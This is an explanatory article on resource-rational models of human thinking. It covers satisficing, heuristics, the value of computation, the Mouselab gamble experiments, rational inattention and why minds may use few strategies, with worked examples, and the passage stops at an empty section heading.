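# Predicting when people use heuristics and approximations: resource-rational models and their applications to trust and delegation

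## What is a resource-rational model of the mind?

A resource-rational model is a mathematical model of thinking that accounts for the time and effort thinking takes. The modeller specifies a problem, the mental operations a person could use on it, and a penalty for the time and effort each operation takes. The modeller then predicts that the person will follow the procedure with the greatest benefit after subtracting the penalties. Psychologists use these models to explain why people take mental shortcuts and to predict when they will. The ideas come from economics and computer science.

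A shopper who needs a jar of tomato sauce might take the first one that looks acceptable. Comparing every jar on the shelf might take ten minutes and save her fifty cents. If she values her time at 18 dollars an hour, those ten minutes are worth 3 dollars to her, so the quick method is better. Choosing a mortgage the same way, by signing the first acceptable offer, would be a mistake, because ten hours of comparison would take 180 dollars' worth of her time and could save her several thousand. The two choices differ in their stakes, which are how much better a right answer is than a wrong one for the person deciding.

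### Economic man and his critics

The classical standard of rational choice ignores the time spent deciding. Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s, assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the decider. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest sum. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning 50 dollars is worth 5 dollars by this calculation, so someone who cares only about the money should not pay 6 dollars for it. As Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, the theory's great attraction is its generality. Anyone who knows a person's utilities can derive a prediction for a new situation, although these predictions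 are often wrong.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon wrote that the theory of rational choice requires people to put a value on every outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and know their probabilities. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, when choices are complex. He suggested that they sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at an "aspiration level", and stop searching when they find something above it. For example, a man selling his house who hears offers one at a time can set an acceptable price of 15,000 dollars and take the first bid that beats it. This can greatly reduce the search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and found in two trial positions that a search aimed only at clearly won positions needed to examine fewer than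 100 of them. The rule later became known as satisficing, and the general idea as bounded rationality, a phrase that comes from Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International, a journal that reprinted the paper.

Satisficing is a heuristic (or shortcut), which is a strategy that ignores information or skips steps to save time or effort. A strategy is any procedure for reaching a judgement or choice. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made heuristics famous mainly for their failures. Their *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974) uses the way people judge distance as its model case: the more clearly people see an object, the nearer they take it to be. This rule has some validity because distant things do look blurrier, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on very clear days. Such errors are called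 biases because they go in a predictable direction rather than varying at random.

Probability judgements go wrong in a similar way. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. The experimenters told some participants that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. By the rules of probability, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of 5.44, but the answers were essentially the same. Participants seemed to judge how much the sketch resembled a typical engineer, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman named representativeness. When they had no sketch, they used the proportions correctly.

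Tversky and Kahneman said that heuristics are generally quite useful, and Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues made this idea the centre of their research programme. In *Simple heuristics*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a procedure for sorting heart-attack patients into high and low risk using at most three yes/no questions, one of which is whether the patient is over 62.5 years old. The procedure can end after the first answer, doesn't depend on how far over 62.5 the patient is, and never weighs one answer against another. It is "fast" because it needs little computation and "frugal" because it needs little information.

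Such a procedure can be fast without being less accurate. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, argue that how well a heuristic works has to be tested, because the assumptions behind supposedly rational methods often fail. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, go further and argue that a mind that ignores information can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased mind that does more computation. A rule that weighs many cues has to estimate many weights, and with little experience to learn from, those estimates are noisy. A shortcut can therefore sometimes be more accurate even when thinking takes no time or effort, which is a stronger claim than that shortcuts save effort.

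Neither research programme supplied a general way to predict which shortcut a person will use next. In Ho and Griffiths's view, the catalogue of heuristics and biases is more accurate than expected utility theory in particular situations but less general. Gigerenzer's theory that the mind is an "adaptive toolbox" leaves a similar gap. In *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of a 2018 doctoral thesis, Lieder calls the choice among tools perhaps the last critical missing piece of that theory.

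### Judging the procedure

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to build programs that reasoned by probability and expected utility. Exact calculation on realistic problems, in medicine for instance, could take far longer than anyone could wait. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz proposed counting the burden of reasoning as part of its value. The value of running a method then depends on both what it adds to knowledge of the problem, such as the patient's likely disease and the prospects of each treatment, and the burden it imposes, such as a delay or a recommendation that the physician cannot follow. Once delay counts, a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, even when its answer is known to fall short of the best.

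Horvitz also distinguished approximations, which give results with a well-defined margin of error, from heuristics, whose performance is uncertain. Further study can turn a heuristic into an approximation. Psychologists use "heuristic" more broadly, for strategies that ignore some information, whether or not anyone has measured their error.

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) formalized the idea. It starts from the observation that no agent can always take the best action outside trivial settings, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes in the meantime. A chess program that searches until it is certain of the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and will lose on time. Choosing the best amount of thinking for each decision doesn't solve the problem, because that choice also requires thinking and is often harder than the original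 decision.

Their solution is to evaluate the program that produces an agent's actions rather than each action separately. Of all the programs a given machine can run, the bounded-optimal one has the highest expected utility across a given range of environments. Such a program must exist. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected tournament score, even if nobody knows which.

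Russell and Subramanian proved which program is best in some simple cases. Suppose each available procedure has a quality *q*, the expected reward from acting on its answer, and a running time *t*. If each second of running time reduces the reward by a fixed amount *c*, the best program is the single procedure with the largest *q* − *ct*. If there is a known deadline, it is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence can be better than running only the highest-quality one. For example, suppose three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. Running them in order, quickest first, has an expected value of 0.25. Running only the highest-quality one has an expected value of 0.21, because seven times out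 of ten the deadline arrives before it has an answer.

### The definition and the method

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, carried this standard over from machines to people. A strategy is resource-rational if, among all the strategies a person's brain can carry out, it has the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected cost of using it. In slightly simplified notation:

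$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \Big( E[\,u(\text{result}) \mid s, h\,] - E[\,\text{cost}(h) \mid s, h\,] \Big)$$

Here *H* is the set of strategies the brain can execute, *s* is the starting situation, including what the person already believes, *u* is the utility of the resulting judgement or choice, and *E* is an average over everything that might happen. The second term is the strategy's opportunity cost, which is the time and mental capacity it ties up multiplied by what they would be worth elsewhere. If this cost were zero and the brain could run any strategy, the formula would reduce to ordinary expected utility. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) measures mental resources in units of information instead of time.

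Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and childhood development have mostly done the optimising in advance. Someone buying a jar of sauce just applies the resulting rule and does not have to solve this equation, which would be harder than comparing the jars. Because experience is limited, Lieder and Griffiths also relax the standard, so that a strategy only has to be the best one given the information these processes have supplied about the world.

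A procedure for building models puts this definition to use. *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) sets out the procedure in four steps, which Lieder and Griffiths later expanded to five. It can be applied, for example, to a person who must choose one of seven gambles, each with several possible payoffs.

1. State the problem and its ideal solution. Here the ideal is to pick the gamble with the highest expected payoff.
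2. Posit the operations the mind has available and what they cost. The person might be able to inspect one payoff at a time, at the price of a second or two, and to compare it with a target.
3. Derive the strategy that makes the best trade between accuracy and cost, using only those operations.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do: the gambles they choose, the payoffs they look at, how long they take.
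5. Where the predictions fail, revise the description of the problem or of the mind's limits and derive the strategy again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The third step sets the approach apart. A traditional theorist imagines a mental process that would produce the observed behaviour, whereas a resource-rational modeller derives the process by calculation. The modeller usually calculates the value of computation, which is the expected benefit of a piece of thinking minus the value of the time and effort it uses. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of satisficing, which Simon proposed from common experience. Economists have proved that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the optimal strategy for certain problems with costly information.

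The fifth step is the risky one, because a modeller who can invent mental limits can make almost any mistake look sensible. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge this and want the limits to be based on independent measurements wherever possible. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths have since expanded the approach into a book, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2026).

### A standard, a method and a factual claim

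People who call the mind resource-rational can mean several different things, and much of the disagreement about the idea comes from confusing these meanings.

A resource-rational model may be meant as a standard for how to think. Lieder's thesis summary explicitly offers resource rationality as a realistic replacement for the demand that people obey logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. The standard does not always favour shortcuts. Lieder and Griffiths remark that spending thousands of hours on astrophysics can be perfectly resource-rational for someone who values new knowledge above everything else. A strategy is judged by its average performance over the situations a person is likely to meet, so someone can fully meet the standard and still sometimes decide too hastily or overthink.

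Or they may be recommending a method that assumes optimality in order to narrow down an endless list of possible mental processes. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) state this as their position, and in their reply to critics they add that successful models show the assumption is useful but cannot prove it true. They are not consistent about this, because the same article proposes redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality, which makes sense only if resource rationality is a standard.

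The factual claim is that people meet the standard, or nearly. The best single figure in Lieder's summary comes from experiments on choosing among several risky gambles, where people were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. That is close, but it covers only one kind of task, and any such score depends on the penalty the researchers assume for each moment of thought. A model can still predict behaviour well if people fall only slightly short of the optimum, or fall short in regular ways. To call a particular decision irrational, however, someone would also need to measure the limits the decision-maker was working under.

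### Forward and inverse models

The models described so far predict what a person will do from the person's goals, beliefs and limits. Ho and Griffiths, writing for engineers whose machines have to work alongside people, call these forward models. Inverse models infer the goals, beliefs or limits from what the person did. People make such inferences every day, as when they see a colleague walk to a burger restaurant at noon and presume that the colleague wants a burger and believes the restaurant is open.

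An inverse model relies on the assumptions of the forward model inside it. Suppose an observer sees the shopper take the first jar of sauce and assumes that she maximises expected utility and knows the whole shelf. The observer must then conclude that she likes this brand at least as well as any other. If the observer instead assumes that she also weighs the time and effort of looking, her choice is weaker evidence about her taste, and may show only that she did not think it worth spending ten minutes on.

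Someone deciding whether to trust an expert's answer needs a forward model to predict when the expert will use a rule of thumb and how often that rule fails on similar questions. They also need an inverse model, because they can't observe the expert's knowledge and effort and must infer them from the answer, the time it took and the expert's past record.

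## How does such a model work out which shortcut a person will take?

Researchers derive these predictions in three ways. They can list the strategies a person knows and calculate which one works best. They can list only the single steps a person can take, such as looking up one price, and have a computer assemble the best strategy from them. Or they can ignore the steps and apply a penalty for using information. The three methods require different assumptions and give different predictions about behaviour.

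### Choosing from a list of known strategies

Suppose we want to predict which of two methods she knows a woman will use to answer a question. The careful method gives the right answer 95% of the time and takes 40 seconds, while the shortcut is right 80% of the time and takes 5 seconds.

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, answer such questions by calculating the value of computation (VOC) of each strategy:

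$$\text{VOC}(s, i) = E[\,U \mid s, i\,] - c \cdot E[\,T \mid s, i\,]$$

Here *s* is the strategy, *i* is the problem, *U* is the utility of the resulting choice, *T* is the time the strategy takes, *c* is the opportunity cost of one second of the person's time, and *E* is again an average. The model predicts that the person will use the strategy with the highest VOC. In *When to use which heuristic* (2015), Lieder and Griffiths define VOC slightly differently, as the gain over acting without thinking. This subtracts the same amount from every strategy's VOC, so the prediction doesn't change.

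Let *V* be the value to the woman of a right answer, with a wrong answer worth nothing, and let *c* be the value of one second of her time. The careful method has a VOC of 0.95*V* − 40*c* and the shortcut has a VOC of 0.80*V* − 5*c*, so the careful method is better when 0.15*V* is greater than 35*c*. If her time is worth $0.01 per second, or $36 an hour, she should switch to the careful method when a right answer is worth more than about $2.33.

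| Stakes (*V*) | Time cost per second (*c*) | VOC of careful method | VOC of shortcut | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.75 | shortcut |
| 5 | 0.01 | 4.35 | 3.95 | careful method |
| 5 | 0.03 | 3.55 | 3.85 | shortcut |
| 20 | 0.03 | 17.80 | 15.85 | careful method |

The shortcut becomes more attractive when the stakes fall or her time becomes more valuable. If *c* triples because a queue is forming behind her, the switching point also triples, to 7.00. Only the ratio of *V* to *c* matters, and care is the better choice when a right answer is worth more than about 233 seconds of her time.

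A deadline works differently from placing a high value on time. If she has to answer within 30 seconds, she can't finish the careful method, so she takes the shortcut however high the stakes are, unless the half-finished careful method already points to an answer. Lieder and Griffiths assumed that it does when they simulated a classic experiment on choosing gambles under a 15-second limit. They counted the elementary operations in each strategy, let each operation take one second, and had the simulated person act on the strategy's best guess so far when time ran out.

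Guessing without thinking is also a strategy. If the question has two possible answers, a guess has a 50% chance of being right and takes no time. The shortcut beats guessing when 0.30*V* is greater than 5*c*. At *c* = 0.01, the same woman should therefore guess when the stakes are below about 0.17, use the shortcut when they are between 0.17 and 2.33, and think carefully when they are above 2.33.

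### How a person could know which strategy is worth using

The calculation above assumes that the woman knows how accurate and how slow her methods are on this question. Early theorists thought people work this out deliberately. In 1978 the psychologists Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell proposed that people choose a decision strategy by explicitly comparing the advantages and disadvantages of each. Lieder and Griffiths point out that a complete comparison would usually take much longer than running the most accurate strategy, and could lead to an endless regress of thinking about thinking.

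Many psychologists responded with models that drop the comparison, in which people learn by trial and error which strategy has worked best on average and use it more. Lieder and Griffiths kept the comparison but simplified it so that it takes little computation. In their model, a person learns to use features of the problem that are visible at a glance to predict how accurate each strategy will be and how long it will take.

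For example, a banker has to decide which of two companies should get a loan, given their ratings on several criteria, some more reliable than others. One strategy, Take-the-Best, finds the most reliable criterion on which the companies differ and ignores the rest. The weighted-additive strategy multiplies every rating by a weight for its criterion and adds up the results. To model such choices, Lieder and Griffiths used three features:

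- the reliability of the best criterion that separates the two options
- the gap in reliability between the best criterion favouring one option and the best criterion favouring the other
- the difference between the number of criteria favouring each option

Take-the-Best will probably be right if one very reliable criterion favours company A and only weak ones favour company B. It is more likely to fail if several fairly good criteria oppose a slightly better one.

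The model combines the features in a weighted sum:

$$\text{VOC}(s, i) \approx \sum_{k} w^{R}_{k,s}\, f_k(i) \;-\; \hat{c} \sum_{k} w^{T}_{k,s}\, f_k(i)$$

Here *f*<sub>*k*</sub>(*i*) is the value of feature *k* on problem *i*. The weights *w*<sup>*R*</sup> turn the features into a predicted reward for strategy *s*, and the weights *w*<sup>*T*</sup> turn them into a predicted time. When an answer can only be right or wrong, another formula converts the first sum into a probability. After each problem, the person compares the predictions with what happened and adjusts the weights of the strategy she used.

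The symbol *ĉ* is her estimate of what her time is worth. She learns it from her reward rate, which is how much she has earned per unit of time so far. Lieder and Griffiths give their simulated people an initial guess that carries the same weight as 60 seconds of experience. If someone moves from a place where good opportunities are rare to one where they are plentiful, her estimate should rise and she should start taking more shortcuts, even on the same problems.

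This stops the regress because a learned formula selects the strategy, so the person doesn't have to reason about the choice. Lieder and Griffiths note that a simple neural network with a few layers could do the sums in one pass, and that a circuit for picking out the largest result needs less than a tenth of a second. The brain could therefore select a strategy in a fraction of a second. This makes the mechanism plausible, but it isn't evidence that the brain has such a circuit. The model also predicts that people will confidently choose the wrong strategy when a new problem looks like familiar ones but differs in a way the features don't capture.

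The person should also sometimes try strategies other than the one with the best record, because otherwise she might never find out that another works better. Lieder and Griffiths handle this with Thompson sampling, a method from statistics. The simulated person draws one random value for each weight from the range that is plausible given her experience, and uses the strategy that looks best with those values. She often tries strategies she knows little about and rarely returns to one that has failed many times. The model therefore predicts the probability that she will use each strategy, and the sharp switch at 2.33 becomes gradual.

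Predicting from features matters most when different problems call for different strategies. Lieder and Griffiths simulated series of 168 decisions in which Take-the-Best was right on some problems and the weighted-additive strategy on the others. When the mix approached half and half, models that learn only which strategy works best on average fell to 50% correct, no better than guessing. The feature-based model stayed above 70%. But Lieder and Griffiths picked the features by hand because they knew these would be informative, and a modeller predicting a new kind of decision would have to guess which features people notice.

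### Building a strategy out of single steps

A model that chooses from a list of strategies cannot predict one that the modeller left out. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, avoid the list by treating thinking as a series of small decisions. After each step, the person either chooses what to examine next or stops and acts. *Psychological Review* published the final version in 2024 as *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*.

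Krueger and colleagues used a task called Mouselab, which psychologists developed to make the steps of a decision visible. The player sees a grid with six columns, one for each gamble, and four rows, one for each possible outcome. She knows how likely each outcome is. Each cell holds the number of points its gamble yields if its outcome occurs, but all the cells start covered. She can click to uncover as many cells as she likes, each for a fee, before choosing a gamble.

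The formal model of this task is a meta-level decision process, which has four parts.

- **Belief states.** A belief state is what the player currently knows: the expected value of each gamble and how uncertain that value is.
- **Computations.** These are the steps she can take to learn more. In Mouselab there are 24, one for each cell.
- **Transitions.** These are the probabilities that a computation will lead from one belief state to another. The player doesn't know what a cell contains, but she knows the range it comes from.
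- **Rewards.** Each computation has a reward of −*k*, where *k* is the fee. Stopping has a reward equal to the expected value of the best-looking gamble.

The player calculates each gamble's expected value, using the average payoff for any she hasn't seen. Suppose payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 75 points, as in the low-stakes version of the task. Suppose also that one outcome has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each.

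At the start, every gamble has an expected value of zero, so choosing immediately has an expected payoff of zero. The player could instead check what gamble A pays under the likely outcome. If the payoff is good, she can take A, and if it is bad, she can take another gamble, whose expected value is still zero. Checking this payoff improves her choice by 20.9 points on average. Checking one of A's unlikely payoffs improves it by only 3.0 points, because that payoff counts a seventh as much toward A's expected value, so she should check the likely outcome first.

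If the cell shows 100 points, gamble A is now worth 70 points to her (0.7 × 100). Looking at gamble B's payoff under the same outcome helps only if that payoff is above 100, which happens about one time in eleven, so a look gains her 2.2 points on average. She should look if it costs 1 or 2 points, but stop and take A if it costs 4 or 8. If the cell had shown −40, she would have set A aside, and a look at B would have been worth the full 20.9 points.

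The resulting shortcut is to check the payoffs under the likeliest outcome, one gamble at a time, and take the first that is high enough. This is Simon's satisficing applied to a single outcome, and the calculation also gives the aspiration level, the payoff that counts as high enough. For a player who looks only at the likeliest outcome, this is about 126 points when the game deducts 1 point per look, 79 when it deducts 4 and 50 when it deducts 8. Krueger and colleagues raise the stakes by doubling the spread of the payoffs, which increases the 79-point threshold to about 207.

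These figures count the benefit of one look at a time, which isn't always enough. Suppose A leads B by 30 points, and no single payoff could raise B by more than 20. One look at B is then worthless by itself, but two looks might change the decision. For this reason *Learning to select computations* (2017), following the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, defines the value of a single computation as the improvement expected from doing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the steps involved. In symbols, the value *W* of being in belief state *b* is

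$$W(b) = \max\Big\{ \max_g \mu_g(b),\;\; \max_x \big( -k + E[\,W(b') \mid b, x\,] \big) \Big\}$$

where μ<sub>*g*</sub>(*b*) is the expected value of gamble *g*, *x* is a computation, and *b*′ is the belief state that the computation leads to. The left-hand term is the value of stopping now. The right-hand term is the value of taking the best next step. The person stops when no further step has a positive value.

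Solving this equation exactly is hard because the 24 cells can be open or closed in almost 17 million combinations, not counting the different numbers they can contain. Krueger and colleagues instead approximate the value of a look by mixing three quantities that are easier to calculate. The benefit of that look alone is an underestimate, the benefit of learning everything about every gamble is an overestimate, and the benefit of learning everything about the gamble in question usually falls in between. A search program then finds the mixture that earns the most points. For each of fifty versions of the task, it tried 500 mixtures and tested each on 10,000 simulated decisions.

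The model produced several strategies that nobody had programmed in. When looks were free, it usually opened nearly everything, which is the weighted-additive strategy. It used Take-the-Best more as one outcome became much more likely than the rest. As the fee for looking rose, it relied more on the satisficing shortcut described above. When the stakes were higher, it moved towards a fuller version of that shortcut that then checks the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles. Krueger and colleagues report that neither of these last two strategies matched any heuristic psychologists already knew. They also tested 2,368 people, who shifted between strategies in broadly the predicted directions but looked at too little information.

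The calculation produced Take-the-Best, which is good evidence that the method can find real shortcuts. But the result depends on which steps the modeller allows and the penalty for each. In Mouselab the experimenter sets the fee, and the model includes no penalty for the arithmetic of combining payoffs, although people have to do it in their heads. Outside the laboratory there is no set fee, so the modeller has to estimate how much effort each mental step takes.

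Nobody could do this calculation in their head while making a decision. According to *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026), finding the best sequence of computations is so demanding that one of the founders of this line of work eventually abandoned the attempt.

### Putting a price on information

Economists often see only a person's final choice, not the steps that led to it. Rational inattention, a theory Christopher Sims introduced in 1998, suits this situation. It assumes that people decide what to attend to by weighing the benefit against the time and effort it takes. For example, a hiring firm can decide how long to interview candidates and what to ask them, and it will leave out questions whose answers aren't worth the time.

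Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), work out what this implies for a choice among a fixed set of options. The person starts with prior beliefs about what each option is worth. She can learn anything she likes about them, as precisely as she likes, and pays according to how much her uncertainty falls. She maximises

$$E[\,v_{\text{chosen}}\,] - \lambda \, I$$

where *v*<sub>chosen</sub> is the payoff of the option she ends up with and λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of information. *I* is the mutual information, which is the average reduction in her uncertainty about the payoffs. Uncertainty here means entropy, defined as

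$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j$$

where *P*<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability she gives to possibility *j*. Entropy is zero when she is certain, and it is highest when all the possibilities seem equally likely. *I* is her entropy before learning minus her average entropy afterwards.

Matějka and McKay prove that the best policy leads to choices that follow a simple rule. If the options' true payoffs are *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the probability of choosing option *i* is

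$$P(i \mid v) = \frac{P^0_i \, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P^0_j \, e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

where *P*<sup>0</sup><sub>*i*</sub> is how often she would choose option *i* on average, over all the payoffs she thought possible. Options that looked good in advance have a high *P*<sup>0</sup> and so a head start. If all the options looked alike in advance, these terms cancel and leave the multinomial logit, a formula that economists had long used to describe choices containing errors. Matějka and McKay thus give a reason for the errors: the person has chosen not to find out enough to avoid them.

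Suppose two options looked equally good to her in advance, but one is worth a dollar more. She picks the better one 98% of the time if λ is 0.25, 73% of the time if λ is 1, and 55% of the time if λ is 5. As λ grows, her choices depend less on what the options are worth and more on what she believed beforehand. Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering λ, because only the ratio of the stakes to λ matters, as with *V* and *c* in the earlier example.

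Suppose the woman in that example initially thinks both answers to her question are equally likely. Under this model, she will be right 80% of the time when the stakes are about 1.4λ and 95% of the time when they are about 2.9λ, with her accuracy rising smoothly between those points. Reaching 95% takes roughly two and a half times as much information as reaching 80%. The strategy-selection model would instead show a mixture of two methods, one right 80% of the time and the other 95%.

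A strong prior belief can stop a person from gathering information. If the woman is already 90% sure of one answer, the formula implies that she will give that answer without looking into the question unless the stakes exceed about 2.2λ. Above that threshold she does look into it, and her accuracy rises from 90% as the stakes grow.

The theory also predicts which details people will ignore. A person who follows the best policy never spends effort distinguishing between two situations in which she would do the same thing. Under rational inattention, adding a second copy of an option also doesn't change the chance that she picks one of the two copies, if she knows beforehand that they have the same payoff. In the standard logit model, the second copy increases that chance, a result that the economist Gérard Debreu criticised in 1960. In psychology, Bhui and colleagues use the same measure of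 mental effort to explain why people choose differently on different occasions and why they tend to repeat earlier choices.

The logit formula depends on using entropy to measure information cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other measures lead to other choice rules. It also shows that a suitable measure can reproduce any rule from a large family of models in which people choose as if random noise had been added to the payoffs. So if people's choices don't fit the logit formula, they may still be paying attention rationally, and entropy may be the wrong measure of information cost.

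### What each approach has to assume

Suppose a bank wants to predict how its loan officers will handle applications. To use the strategy-selection model, the bank needs to know which methods the officers know, and how accurate each one is and how long it takes on different kinds of application. It also needs to know which features of an application the officers notice. The model then predicts which method an officer will use, how long she will take and what kind of mistake she will make. It works well in trades where people learn a few standard procedures, but badly where they improvise.

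To use a meta-level decision process, the bank needs a list of the steps an officer can take, such as checking an income or telephoning an employer, instead of a list of methods. It also needs to know how much time and effort each step takes and what it might reveal. The model then predicts which documents she will open, in what order, and when she will stop. This approach predicts more than any other, and its predictions can be checked at many points against a record of what she opened. It also requires the most calculation, which is why its successes so far come mostly from small, well-defined tasks like Mouselab.

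Rational inattention uses only the payoffs, the officers' prior beliefs and a value for λ to predict how often officers will approve good and bad applications. It cannot predict how long they will take or which shortcut they will use, because it doesn't model the steps of a decision. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* describes the information-theoretic approach as more abstract because it leaves out mechanisms and keeps only the trade-off between utility and information. Rational inattention also makes the strong assumption that officers are free to learn anything. Real officers can ask only the questions their forms and databases allow, and a fact that carries little information in the mathematical sense may take a week to obtain.

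All three approaches include a penalty on thinking (*c*, *k* or λ) that nobody can observe directly. The most informative test is to estimate this penalty from one set of decisions, then use that value to predict how behaviour will change when the stakes or the time limit change.

### Why a few strategies can be enough

According to dual-process theories, which are among the most influential ideas in psychology, people have just two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and error-prone, and System 2 is slow and accurate. But if every problem has its own best amount of thinking, we might expect people to have many more strategies. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) ask how many systems a mind should have if it makes the best use of limited resources. They find that the number depends on how much the environment varies and how hard it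 is to decide which system to use.

The 95% and 80% methods show why. Suppose time is worth 0.01 per second, and half of the woman's problems have stakes of 1 and half have stakes of 5. After subtracting the value of her time, she averages 2.35 per problem if she always uses the shortcut and 2.45 if she is always careful. Picking the better method for each problem would raise her average to 2.55, a gain of 0.10 over always being careful, which equals ten seconds of her time. If she needs more than ten seconds to work out which kind of problem she is facing, she would do better to be careful every time. If all her problems had stakes of 5, she would have no use for the shortcut.

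A third method would help less. Suppose she could also learn one that is right 90% of the time and takes 20 seconds. It would be the best of the three only for stakes between 1.5 and 4, so she would never use it on her current problems. If a third of her problems had stakes of 3, with the rest split evenly between 1 and 5, it would save her the equivalent of less than two seconds per problem. The slight extra difficulty of choosing among three methods could easily cancel that saving.

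Milli and colleagues calculated the best set of systems for simulated environments. In an earlier version of the work, *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), they studied a single choice between two options and a planning task in which each move affects later ones. Whenever the best number of systems was two, one was fast and error-prone and the other was slow and accurate. In the 2021 paper, they also report that, over a plausible range of conditions, the best fast system does no deliberation at all.

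This gives one reason a mind might divide its work as dual-process theories describe, but it doesn't show that human minds did so for that reason. In other environments, the same calculation favours a different number of systems. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) offers a competing explanation, which traces the division to a preference for procedures with short descriptions. In that account, strategies are penalised for their complexity, measured in bits, so a simple rule can be the better choice even when it saves no time.

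## Do people switch between careful methods and shortcuts when the theory says they should?

People mostly switch when the theory says they should, but they often don't switch enough. In experiments on gambles, investments, sorting and chess, people usually think more when thinking is worth more, and less when it takes more time or money. The models predict the direction of these changes much better than their size. People tend to adjust too little, both when thinking stops being worthwhile and when it becomes worthwhile again.

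### Deadlines and lopsided odds

A time limit can make a shortcut more accurate than a full calculation. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, found this by simulating ten decision strategies on a computer. They measured the effort each strategy took by counting its elementary operations, such as reading a number or adding two numbers.

Suppose a woman has 15 seconds to choose among four gambles. Each gamble has a payoff for each of the same four possible outcomes, and each reading, multiplication, addition or comparison takes her one second. Calculating the expected value of the first gamble takes eight readings, four multiplications and three additions, which uses all 15 seconds and leaves three gambles unexamined. If she instead finds the most likely outcome and then the gamble that pays most under it, she needs eight readings and six comparisons,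 which take 14 seconds.

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people switch strategies in this way, in a paper published in 1988. In the first experiment, as Lieder and Griffiths describe it, participants chose among gambles with payoffs of up to $9.99. Some problems had a 15-second limit and others had none. In some problems, one outcome was much more likely than the rest, and in others the outcomes were about equally likely. Each number stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, so the researchers could measure how much time people spent looking at the payoffs for the most likely outcome. Someone calculating every expected value should spend about a quarter of the time there, while someone using a shortcut might spend all of it there.

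Participants, who got no feedback on their choices, concentrated more on the most likely outcome when they had a deadline and when that outcome was much more likely than the others. Lieder and Griffiths's model reproduced both effects after training on simulated gambles, with time valued at $7 an hour. It predicted that fast strategies would become about 30% more common under the deadline and 44% more common when one outcome was much more likely.

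Switching to shortcuts under a deadline is by itself weak evidence that people choose strategies well, because they may have no alternative. It is better evidence when they switch because the odds are lopsided, since they could still examine every payoff.

*When time is money* reports two experiments in which slower decisions earned less. Participants generally adapted, but they could do badly when some features of the task favoured speed and others favoured care. Under this kind of time pressure, people told to emphasise accuracy had lower expected payoffs than people told to save effort.

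### Learning which strategy suits a setting

People don't always know in advance which strategy will work. *SSL* (Rieskamp and Otto, 2006) studied how they learn this. Participants made 168 choices between two investments, each described by five yes/no criteria, and received feedback. One group's problems were best solved by Take-the-Best, and the other's by weighing all the criteria. Take-the-Best is a shortcut that uses only the most reliable criterion separating the options. In Lieder and Griffiths's simulation of the experiment, the suitable strategy won 92% of the time and the unsuitable one 58%.

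At first, participants preferred to weigh all the information. Rieskamp and Otto tracked how this changed over seven blocks of 24 choices by looking at the problems on which the two strategies gave opposite answers. The first group's answers agreed with Take-the-Best more and more often, and the second group's less and less.

They explain the change with a trial-and-error theory called strategy selection learning (SSL). A person uses each strategy in proportion to the reward she has learned to expect from it. For example, if her expectations for two strategies are 6 and 4, she uses the first 60% of the time.

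*The importance of learning when making inferences* applies the same theory to two other experiments. In one, participants did not anticipate which strategy would succeed and found it only through experience. In the other, participants adapted slowly when the environment changed. A model that correctly predicts what experienced people do may therefore be wrong about newcomers, or about experts whose field has just changed.

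Lieder and Griffiths's feature-based model also reproduced the shift in Rieskamp and Otto's experiment, but SSL's average squared error was less than half as large. Lieder and Griffiths reply that this comparison assumes people use only these two strategies. The experiment is also a poor test of whether people use a problem's features to choose a strategy, because each group faced only one type of problem and needed only to learn which strategy worked best on average.

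### Choosing a method for each problem

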